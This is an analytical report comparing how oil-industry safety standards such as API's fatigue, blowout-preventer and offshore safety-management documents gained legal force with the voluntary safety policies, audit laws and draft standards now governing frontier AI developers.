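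The union left the committee in August 2009, complaining that management outnumbered it. It had one to three representatives, compared with about 15 to 20 from the refining, chemical and construction industries. API issued RP 755 without the union in April 2010.

The CSB's staff criticised the choice of which duties RP 755 made compulsory. The standard used "should" for having a written fatigue policy, making a named manager accountable, assessing staffing needs and considering fatigue when investigating an accident. It used "shall" for individual workers, who had to tell their supervisors when they were too tired to work safely. API acknowledged in its technical guide to RP 755 that people often judge their own tiredness poorly, so one of the few firm requirements relied on exhausted workers to make a judgement that people often get wrong.

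RP 755 did set numerical limits on working hours. During an outage, when a unit is shut down for maintenance, employees could work 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts, or 168 hours in two weeks. US rules for nuclear plants allowed no more than 72 hours in any seven days, and gave operators at least three days off in every 15 during outages. In its guide, API justified the longer hours by arguing that a company with a full fatigue programme would be managing the other causes of tiredness. But RP 755 did not require most of that programme, so a company could adopt the longer hours without many of the measures meant to make them safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warned that consistently working up to these limits would be unacceptable in the UK.

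In May 2019, API announced a second edition of its fatigue standard that would further tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days, according to Insurance Journal's *Petroleum Industry Revises Standard for Reducing Workers’ Fatigue* (2019). API changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made the riskiest exceptions harder to approve. The CSB accepted this edition in January 2021, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021), almost 14 years after it had asked for a standard. The CSB did not list which statements had changed, so the size of the improvement is hard to measure.

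### The Macondo recommendation

The CSB also investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In June 2014 it asked API to publish an offshore standard on safety critical elements, meaning the equipment, procedures and staffing that prevent a major accident or limit its effects. The goal was to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The CSB asked for:

- minimum "shall" requirements for managing these elements
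- methods for identifying each element, and a performance standard for it
- continuous monitoring throughout its life
- independent verification
- indicators of how well the company was managing it

API issued a fourth edition of RP 75, its document on offshore safety management, rather than a separate standard, and pointed to its work in founding COS. On 18 June 2025 the CSB's three board members voted to close the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action", 11 years after making it and 15 years after the blowout. The board found that RP 75 lacked the terminology the CSB had asked for, but that the new edition contained considerable requirements and should, "if followed", prevent similar accidents or reduce their consequences (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*).

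This may have been a reasonable outcome, but it is hard to tell from the record. The CSB accepted that API had met the objectives "or a majority" of them, but it did not say which, if any, were unmet, or match the five requests to clauses of RP 75. API had also founded COS three years before the CSB's recommendation. In the RP 941 case, by contrast, the CSB checked each request and rejected the result.

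### The case for flexible wording

API's replies on RP 941 were mostly about its style guide and the curves, but there is a stronger, broader argument for flexible wording. A single document may apply to refineries of different ages, built from different steels and processing different crude oils, so a rule that suits one plant may be wasteful or even dangerous at another. Tesoro's replacement exchangers were much safer, yet some of their carbon steel parts were designed to run above 400 °F. The CSB's proposed ban might have prohibited some of those parts, depending on the hydrogen pressure.

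Rigid rules can also become outdated. The CSB examined the 2008 edition of RP 941, which was replaced in 2016. If that edition had contained a mistaken "shall," engineers might have had to follow it for years after learning that it was wrong.

These are good reasons to let a company choose how to control a hazard, but weaker reasons to let it choose whether to control the hazard at all. A requirement to measure operating temperatures, or explain in writing why this is unnecessary, would suit any refinery. The nuclear rules on working hours also allow for emergencies, when a supervisor can waive the limits, but only after reviewing the worker's previous 14 days. The CSB had suggested that API follow the format of the general American standard on workplace safety management, which applies to every kind of workplace but still has many firm requirements.

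### Anthropic's pause pledge

AI developers face the same choice between firm and flexible wording, and Anthropic has explained its choice in detail. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In a passage that PC Gamer quoted, it implied that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

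Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the company's most demanding measures from requirements to recommendations, or in API's terms from "shall" to "should". The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

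Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

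The argument has some force, since a lone pause might achieve little. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them is bound to stop. Anthropic's answer was to add three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
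- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one serious rival is careless, the situation it gave as its reason for changing the policy. In such cases it says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

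Anthropic has slowed down since then, though no rule required it to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to work on security. It also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model can help improve later ones. Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same blog post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Until he does, Anthropic is free to shorten the wait.

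### Thresholds and who judges them

Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them, but it does not put a number on "significantly". When a model passes a threshold, Anthropic mainly recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed lists of safeguards because it found the lists too rigid for models that do not exist yet. Flexible wording appeals to refiners for much the same reason.

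The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. One way to meet it is for AI to have plausibly helped double the rate of progress. Suppose that without significant help from AI, developers would triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of gains into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

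In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 2 November Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had decided that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts, so outsiders could not check the basis for the decision.

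Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that it had met its own threshold just before a stock-market listing, when it had a commercial reason to wait. It also allowed expectations to count, which makes sense when measurements arrive late. But the day before the declaration, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Some duties in the policy apply only to individual models that cross the threshold, so it was unclear which of these duties the November decision triggered. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The measures it had planned for this point include more security research and logging all critical development work, but not a pause.

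Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, with a public log of the changes. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update as the threshold approached, to preserve human control over the development of its models.

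Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date, but it also lets a company rewrite a rule that it has broken. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it admitted in October 2024 to finishing a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed and poorer tests. The change may have been sensible, but anyone could see the original lapse because the policy set a specific deadline.

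Anthropic still sets some precise goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. By its own account it met the goal on 6 October. It announced this on 19 October and described the comparison in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). These goals are not binding and Anthropic assessed the result itself, but an outsider with the data could check it.

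Other developers have written similar exceptions. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies relied mainly on their own staff to judge when a model had reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers what a framework should contain but lets each member choose its own thresholds.

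### Two clauses an auditor could test

Changing "should" to "shall" is not enough if the rest of the sentence stays vague. The oil clause below already uses "shall". The numbers in the rewritten clauses are illustrations, and experts would have to choose the real ones.

| | RP 755, section 4.8 (2010 edition) | Anthropic's policy, Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Present wording | The fatigue programme "shall" be designed so that, over long periods, employees do not "frequently" work "at or near" the limits on hours. | When it is in the lead, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". |
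| What an auditor cannot settle | How often is "frequently", and how close is "near"? | How big is a "significant" lead, and what does the company believe? |
| Rewritten clause | No employee shall work six or more consecutive 12-hour shifts more than twice in any 90 days. A manager shall sign a written reason for any exception before the shift begins. | Anthropic shall not train or deploy a more capable model until an outside reviewer confirms that its safety case meets published criteria. This duty ends only when a rival's model reaches 90% of Anthropic's best score on tests named in advance. |
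| Evidence to check | Shift records and signed exceptions | The reviewer's letter, training dates and test scores |

Suppose an operator works six 12-hour shifts in a row three times in 90 days. Under the present wording, the refinery could argue that three times is not frequent. Under the rewritten clause, the refinery would fail the audit unless a manager had signed an exception. In the AI case, if Anthropic's best score were 80, a rival would need at least 72 to end the delay, regardless of what Anthropic's executives believed.

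Both rewritten clauses could still be gamed. A refinery could schedule everyone for five long shifts in a row, week after week, and still comply. An AI developer could choose tests that suited it, and a rival could keep its best model secret. The reviewer would still have to judge the safety case, and the value of that judgement depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer. The AI clause would also still let Anthropic stop delaying when a careless rival caught up.

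SAFA would face the same task with its planners' existing promises. The three companies could agree fairly easily on test scores for released models. Agreeing on what counts as a lead might also require comparing unreleased models, which competition law could make difficult without the waiver Amodei has requested.

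## How private standards gain legal force

Even an auditable clause binds nobody until a company accepts it or a government imposes it. US regulators have made many American Petroleum Institute (API) documents legally binding on offshore drillers through incorporation by reference, which means citing a private standard in a regulation instead of reprinting it. AI standards can enter law in several other ways, most of which carry less legal weight.

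### How a citation becomes a rule

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be impractical or conflict with other law. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. The policy saves agencies the cost of drafting standards, lets them draw on the expertise of outside engineers, and spares companies from having to meet two sets of specifications.

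Offshore, the process usually runs like this:

1. API or another body publishes an edition of a document.
2. The regulator reviews it, proposes a rule citing the title, edition and date, and invites public comment.
3. The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, approves the citation.
4. The regulator publishes the final rule and adds the document to a list in section 250.198 of its regulations.
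5. Other sections tell operators which documents, or which parts of them, they must follow for which equipment.

An industry standard that a regulator incorporates by reference "has the force and effect of law", according to MMS's *Outer Continental Shelf; oil, gas, and sulphur operations*. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over its safety work. BSEE's *Production Measurement Documents Incorporated by Reference* (2012) explains that incorporation adds technical requirements without lengthening the federal code. By 28 April 2010, eight days after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, MMS had incorporated 97 consensus standards into its offshore rules.

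Each citation covers only the edition it names. If a rule automatically adopted each new edition, an API committee ballot could change federal law without public notice, and a court might object that the agency had handed its power to a private association. The drawback of citing a fixed edition is that the law falls behind when API updates the standard.

In the opening pages of *Blowout Prevention Equipment Systems for Drilling Wells* (2012), API disclaims any warranty that the document is accurate or complete and any liability for how people use it. A regulator that cites the document takes on responsibility for its content that API has declined.

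### Standard 53 and the blowout preventer

API Standard 53 began as a recommended practice, RP 53. In 2010 the federal rule on maintaining blowout preventers referred to the 1997 edition and required companies to meet or exceed certain sections. One of those sections advised taking the equipment apart for a full inspection every three to five years. API had written "should", but the regulation made the inspection mandatory. In 2011 the regulator cited BP and Transocean for not doing this inspection on the Deepwater Horizon.

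The regulator had tried to do the same for every incorporated document, with a sentence in its emergency drilling rule of October 2010 stating that "should" in any of them meant "must". Companies objected that API's committees had written thousands of these provisions as advice, and the final rule of August 2012 dropped the sentence. The objection was reasonable, since advice is often too broad to obey literally. But without that sentence, the regulator had to rely on API to write more requirements, or write them itself.

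In November 2012, API published Standard 53, which replaced much of the old advice with requirements. It required subsea blowout preventers to have two sets of shear rams, the blades that cut through the drill pipe so that the preventer can close, with some leeway for moored rigs. In Offshore's *API, BSEE release new standards, rules*, API's director of standards, David Miller, said that every API standard draws on expert input from industry and regulatory agencies.

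BSEE adopted API's standard in April 2016, in a rule that gathered its scattered requirements on blowout preventers into one part (BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016)). It also wrote the two sets of shear rams into the rule itself and gave companies five years to install them. Companies had to follow the regulation wherever it conflicted with the standard. An agency can therefore use a private standard as a base and tighten the parts it finds weak.

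A regulator can also loosen the requirements it adds to a private standard. In May 2019 BSEE relaxed some of its own requirements on blowout preventers. Four years later the Interior Department, under a different president, said the 2019 rule had weakened safety provisions. The department was criticising its political opponents, but it did reverse some of the changes. Both administrations kept Standard 53 as the base, so the private text was more stable than the government's additions.

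### Old editions and restricted access

BSEE first cited Standard 53 in its regulations 41 months after API published it. API issued an addendum in July 2016, three months after BSEE had adopted the standard, and BSEE did not adopt the addendum until its May 2019 rule, 34 months later. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) records the update in its database of incorporated standards (NIST, 2019).

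By then API had published a fifth edition, in December 2018. The database links it to a rule of August 2023 in NIST (2023) and a rule of June 2026 in NIST's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). Neither listing shows whether the rule adopted the edition or only discussed it. An engineer who wants to know which edition is law has to read the regulation itself, and BSEE amended its general section on preventers again in August 2026.

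Other documents have lasted longer. One version of the federal list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, cites API's 1991 guidance on platform piping, which API reaffirmed in 2000. Reaffirmation means the committee reviewed the text and saw no need to change it, so age alone does not prove that a standard is out of date. But the regulator has also had to update citations because the old editions were out of print and companies could no longer easily get the text they had to obey. The June 2026 rule brought in nine safety documents, including four on managing the integrity of equipment and one on well workovers, according to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

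An older version of MMS's *Documents incorporated by reference* regulation let the agency adopt a revised edition of a standard without prior public comment if the revision improved safety or reflected new standard technology, and did not impose "undue costs" on companies. This kept some citations current, but it also favoured cheap revisions, since a costly one had to go through the slower public comment process even if it would prevent more accidents.

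Public access is a separate problem because API owns the copyright in its standards and sells them, so the government cannot simply print them in the code. People can read a copy at the regulator's office or the Office of the Federal Register, and API lets them view many of the incorporated documents online but not print or copy them. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the non-profit Public.Resource.Org to post incorporated standards for non-commercial use. Standards bodies argue that sales pay for the drafting. Losing this income could also affect API's independence, because it would then depend more on its members' dues.

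### The tests that no rule covered

The worst gap at Macondo was a missing requirement, not an outdated edition of a standard. The crew misread a negative-pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas pushed in from the rock. Pressure should not build up in a sealed well, but the drill pipe showed about 1,400 pounds per square inch, and the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for it. Federal rules did not cover the test, and the National Commission found that industry standards neither required it nor described how to run it and read the result.

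The rules had a similar gap on cement. The commission's *Lessons Learned* recounts that Halliburton's mixture for Macondo had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and that its managers let the job proceed, apparently without first confirming that a test had succeeded. No federal rule obliged them to stop. The Montara blowout off Australia, caused by a cement failure in August 2009, had been a recent warning. Halliburton had done the cementing there too, and the Australian inquiry concluded that nobody had required or expected it to do more than follow the operator's instructions.

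When a regulator relies on industry standards, its rules can have the same gaps. In May 2010, a month after the blowout, API published its guidance on isolating zones that could flow into a well. The regulator incorporated it that October and required negative-pressure tests in the same rule. MMS could have written its own rules earlier, since the 1995 act lets agencies depart from private standards, but it had few engineers and had come to rely on the industry's. The policy of preferring private standards made it easier for a weak regulator to leave the gap open, though it did not cause the gap by itself.

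### The routes open to AI standards

Frontier AI laws mostly do not cite a particular standard. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but lets them choose which ones. Industry practice can also enter the law without a standard. Rebecca Kern reports in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed.

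The table shows where each route stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Status | Who approves | Legal benefit | Who can withdraw recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | A state agency designates auditors | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | The same agency |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | The European Commission and a board of member states | Signatories can use it to show compliance | The Commission and the board, on review |
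| EU harmonised standards | Enacted mechanism | European standards bodies write them; the Commission cites them | Presumption of compliance | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | The Commerce Department licenses auditors and their methods | Meets a duty to undergo assessment; auditors get immunity | The Commerce Department |
| INCITS 594202x | Standard in drafting | An ANSI-accredited committee | None by itself | The standards bodies |
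| Negligence lawsuits | Existing case law | A judge or jury, in each case | Evidence of reasonable care | No single body |

### Enacted law in California and Europe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become a designated independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must consider existing standards, including those written by AI companies, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing developers. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

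A developer gains little by hiring an independent verification organization (IVO). If someone sues over harm from the developer's AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. No company has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's unofficial summary, *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). In January 2026 the bill still created a state commission to run the scheme, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom promotes independent verification and says it takes no donations from corporations. Without the presumption, a jury can still find against a developer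 that passed a lenient audit, but developers lose their strongest reason to volunteer for an audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice describes how they can do it. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission and the member states' board judged it adequate in August 2025. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show it some other way. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

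Harmonised standards carry more weight than the Code. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. Companies can still comply by other means, so this is less binding than incorporation by reference. The Commission can also withdraw a citation if a standard proves inadequate. Its 2023 request for AI standards covered high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not frontier models, so frontier developers have the Code instead. The EU has also had a dispute over access to standards, and in 2024 its highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them can override copyright.

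### A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed IVO to assess their safety work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

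The government would approve the auditor's methods rather than a published standard. Each applicant would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. SAFA would be very unlikely to qualify because AI developers plan to fund it, but an IVO could use its standards.

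Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing private auditors to putting detailed technical standards into law, because a licensed auditor can change its methods as the technology changes (King). The offshore record supports him on this point, since an old edition of an API standard stays in force until someone amends the rule. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

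The weakness is that two honest auditors could apply the bill's test to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, much as two refineries could read "frequently" differently. An IVO would judge whether a developer reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Multiplying chance by damage gives a risk of $10 billion, so the model would pass. At a 1 in 10 chance, the risk would be $100 billion and it would fail. The bill does not require this arithmetic or say how to value deaths, and a cautious regulator could demand much more.

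A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The verification section does not give the developer this immunity. Protecting IVOs from lawsuits may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it also removes one reason for them to be strict, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main incentive.

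The July text would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

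If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, which improves the odds for a stricter version. But at a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the panel that lawmakers first had to decide what an AI audit would measure. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

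### A standard in drafting

INCITS, a committee for information technology standards, is drafting a framework for managing frontier AI risks from start to finish. The ANSI-accredited project, INCITS 594202x, uses cyberattacks and biological threats as its main examples. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project, and ANSI chose him to moderate a session on it at its July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

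The standard would be voluntary, but laws that require developers to explain which standards they use would give it some influence. A company could cite INCITS in its published framework, and the state or federal government could then hold the company to what it published. California's agency could also draw on the standard when it sets criteria for IVOs. A federal agency could incorporate the standard by reference, as the 1995 act encourages, but it would first need a law giving it power over frontier models.

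The Forum's members know the technology, but like API's members, they would have to follow any standards a government adopted. If the US government turned to INCITS simply because nothing else was ready, it would repeat the practice in offshore oil regulation of making rules from whatever standards the industry had already written.

### Industry practice in court

Courts can give a standard legal weight without any legislature acting. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. American courts generally accept industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they do not treat it as conclusive. Breaking a regulation usually counts more heavily against the defendant, and in many states it can establish lack of care by itself. So when a regulation incorporates an industry standard, regulators can enforce it, and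 violating it can also become stronger evidence of negligence.

The best-known case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a 1928 gale off New Jersey, and neither had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, even though most tugs did not carry radios as standard equipment. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting available precautions, and that courts must decide what care requires. The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy under maritime law, but judges and textbooks have since applied its reasoning to negligence.

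Macondo had a similar problem because the industry's standards included no procedure for the negative-pressure test. A court could still ask whether a careful company would have written its own.

Under the same rule, an AI developer that followed SAFA's or INCITS's standard could offer that as evidence of care, but a jury could still find the standard too weak. Someone harmed by an open-weight model could cite the same standard to argue that its developer had been careless, even if that developer had never agreed to the standard or helped write it. Judges have decided few cases about harm from frontier models, so it is uncertain how far developers owe a duty of care to strangers.

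## How voluntary codes became law

API's standard on blowout preventers became federal law 41 months after API published it. Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), API's guide to managing safety across a whole offshore operation, took more than 17 years. The federal regulator had proposed this approach before API started writing the guide, but held off on a rule so that companies could adopt API's version voluntarily. The government made RP 75 mandatory six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. American policy on frontier AI also relies mainly on voluntary promises, so the reasons for this delay and its consequences are relevant to AI.

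### API asks for time

In 1989 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had doubts about its own inspections. Its inspectors visited every platform each year, but an expert panel, the Marine Board, told MMS that an operator could comply with the regulations and still not be safe. An internal task force recommended that MMS require every operator to write and follow an MMS-approved safety programme. MMS recounted this history in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994).

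MMS published the idea on 2 July 1991 as the Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP). An equipment rule might require a valve to withstand a certain pressure, whereas a management programme requires the company to decide who checks the valve, train that person, control any changes to the valve and investigate if it fails. MMS cited estimates that human and organisational errors were the root cause of up to 80% of accidents, and equipment rules do little to prevent such errors.

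Many commenters urged MMS to put off any regulation and let API write a voluntary standard first. MMS did so, and its staff joined the API subcommittee that drafted it. API published the standard, RP 75, in May 1993, and about 600 people attended three workshops on how to use it. In June 1994 MMS postponed its rule for two years to see how many companies would adopt RP 75.

The request had some merit, because offshore companies knew their own operations and were more likely to use a text they had helped to write. MMS also thought RP 75 covered most of what it wanted. But the voluntary version dropped the task force's main recommendation, because no regulator had to approve a company's programme.

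RP 75 also had gaps. It did not explicitly cover job safety analysis, in which workers review the hazards of a task just before starting it. API later argued that this measure was the most likely to change workers' behaviour. Drilling rigs were another weak point, since operators usually hire them from contractors. As late as 2009, API was arguing that operators should not have to write safety programmes for hired mobile rigs, a category that included the Deepwater Horizon.

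### Counting the companies that adopted it

MMS judged the experiment largely on what companies told it. A committee of API and the Offshore Operators Committee, another industry group, ran a yearly survey with the agency's help. MMS also interviewed 20 companies and asked about SEMP during routine inspections.

In July 1996, at the end of the two years, the agency's director, Cynthia Quarterman, said operators were "well on their way" to carrying out their plans. She still wanted another year of data, according to the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (1996). MMS had plenty of written plans but too little evidence that offshore crews were following them.

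In August 1997, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) announced in *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* that SEMP would stay voluntary as long as the agency saw satisfactory progress across the industry. MMS expected some companies to stay out and thought this would worsen their safety results. To identify them, it planned to rank all operators by performance, meet each one every year and spend more time with the worst performers.

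This was a serious plan, but it depended on bad management showing up in the figures, and blowouts on the scale of Macondo are too rare for that. A company that plans its wells carelessly can go many years without one, and its record will look as good as a careful competitor's.

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which replaced MMS in 2010, later published figures suggesting that enthusiasm had faded. In 1998, operators accounting for 98% of offshore production reported having a programme. By 2006, the figure was about 60%, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). In 2009, 54% of operators had a programme, and some of them had adopted only parts of RP 75.

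The 2009 figure counts companies and the 1998 figure counts production, so they are not directly comparable. If ten of 100 operators produced 90% of the oil, and those ten and 44 of the others had programmes, only 54% of operators would be covered but about 95% of production would be. In its cost estimates, BOEMRE also assumed that every highly active operator already had a programme, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 60% for production. Still, nearly half of the operators, probably most of them small, had no programme 16 years after API published RP 75.

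### The proposal and the objections

According to API, MMS said at a meeting in 2003 that it saw no need for a mandatory programme. By May 2006 it had reopened the question, publishing an early notice with 22 questions for the industry. On 17 June 2009 it proposed a rule that drew on four parts of RP 75: analysing hazards, managing changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment in sound condition.

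MMS told companies at a workshop in September 2009 that it had not received the detailed information it needed. The trade groups replied that they had answered all 22 questions, and that the agency should suspend the rule and ask again if it still lacked information. The National Commission criticised API's resistance, and Oil & Gas IQ's summary of the commission's findings also blames members of Congress and several administrations for failing to support stronger regulation.

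The industry made its fullest case in a letter to MMS dated 15 September 2009, in which the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) found "no compelling reason" to make the programmes compulsory. They argued that the rate of recordable and lost-workday injuries offshore had fallen by more than 80%, from 3.39 in 1996 to 0.64 in 2008. They also thought the rule would turn good programmes into paperwork, because companies would have to rewrite plans that already worked. They added that many operators routinely analysed hazards without a written procedure.

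The paperwork objection was fair, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster gave it some support, since the companies involved had plenty of written procedures. The injury figures were much weaker evidence. They mostly count falls, cuts and crushed fingers, so they are a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of rare, large accidents such as blowouts and explosions. BP had made the same mistake at Texas City, where the Chemical Safety Board found after the 2005 explosion that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety and neglected the major hazards.

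The letter also discussed blowouts. MMS had supported its proposal with 33 accident investigations, and the trade groups noted that 14 of them (42%) involved a loss of well control. They conceded that poorly maintained equipment had played a part in several, but found it hard to see how a mandatory programme would have changed the outcome. They described well control as already "vital and highly scrutinized" and wrote that in most of these accidents, safety systems and training had worked exceptionally well and let people leave the rig safely.

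The Macondo well blew out seven months later. On 27 April 2010, a week after the explosion, API denied a news report that the industry had tried to stop the new rules. In *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, Van Ryan (2010) wrote that API supported effective safety programmes but worried that this rule would be confusing. She listed the three options that API recommended to MMS, two of which began with suspending the rulemaking.

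### The mandatory rule

The Interior Department announced the new rule in September 2010 and published it on 15 October. The rule renamed the programmes Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) and gave companies until November 2011 to put them in place. The department could move quickly because it already had a 2009 proposal and could adopt an existing document, RP 75. BOEMRE incorporated all of RP 75 by reference, including the parts the proposal had left out.

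The third option API had listed was to adopt RP 75 as the model for offshore safety planning. BOEMRE used API's text but made it mandatory, though API had fought to keep it voluntary. Most commenters on the proposal had also wanted the programmes to stay voluntary. BOEMRE replied that the only way to get every operator to have one was to require it.

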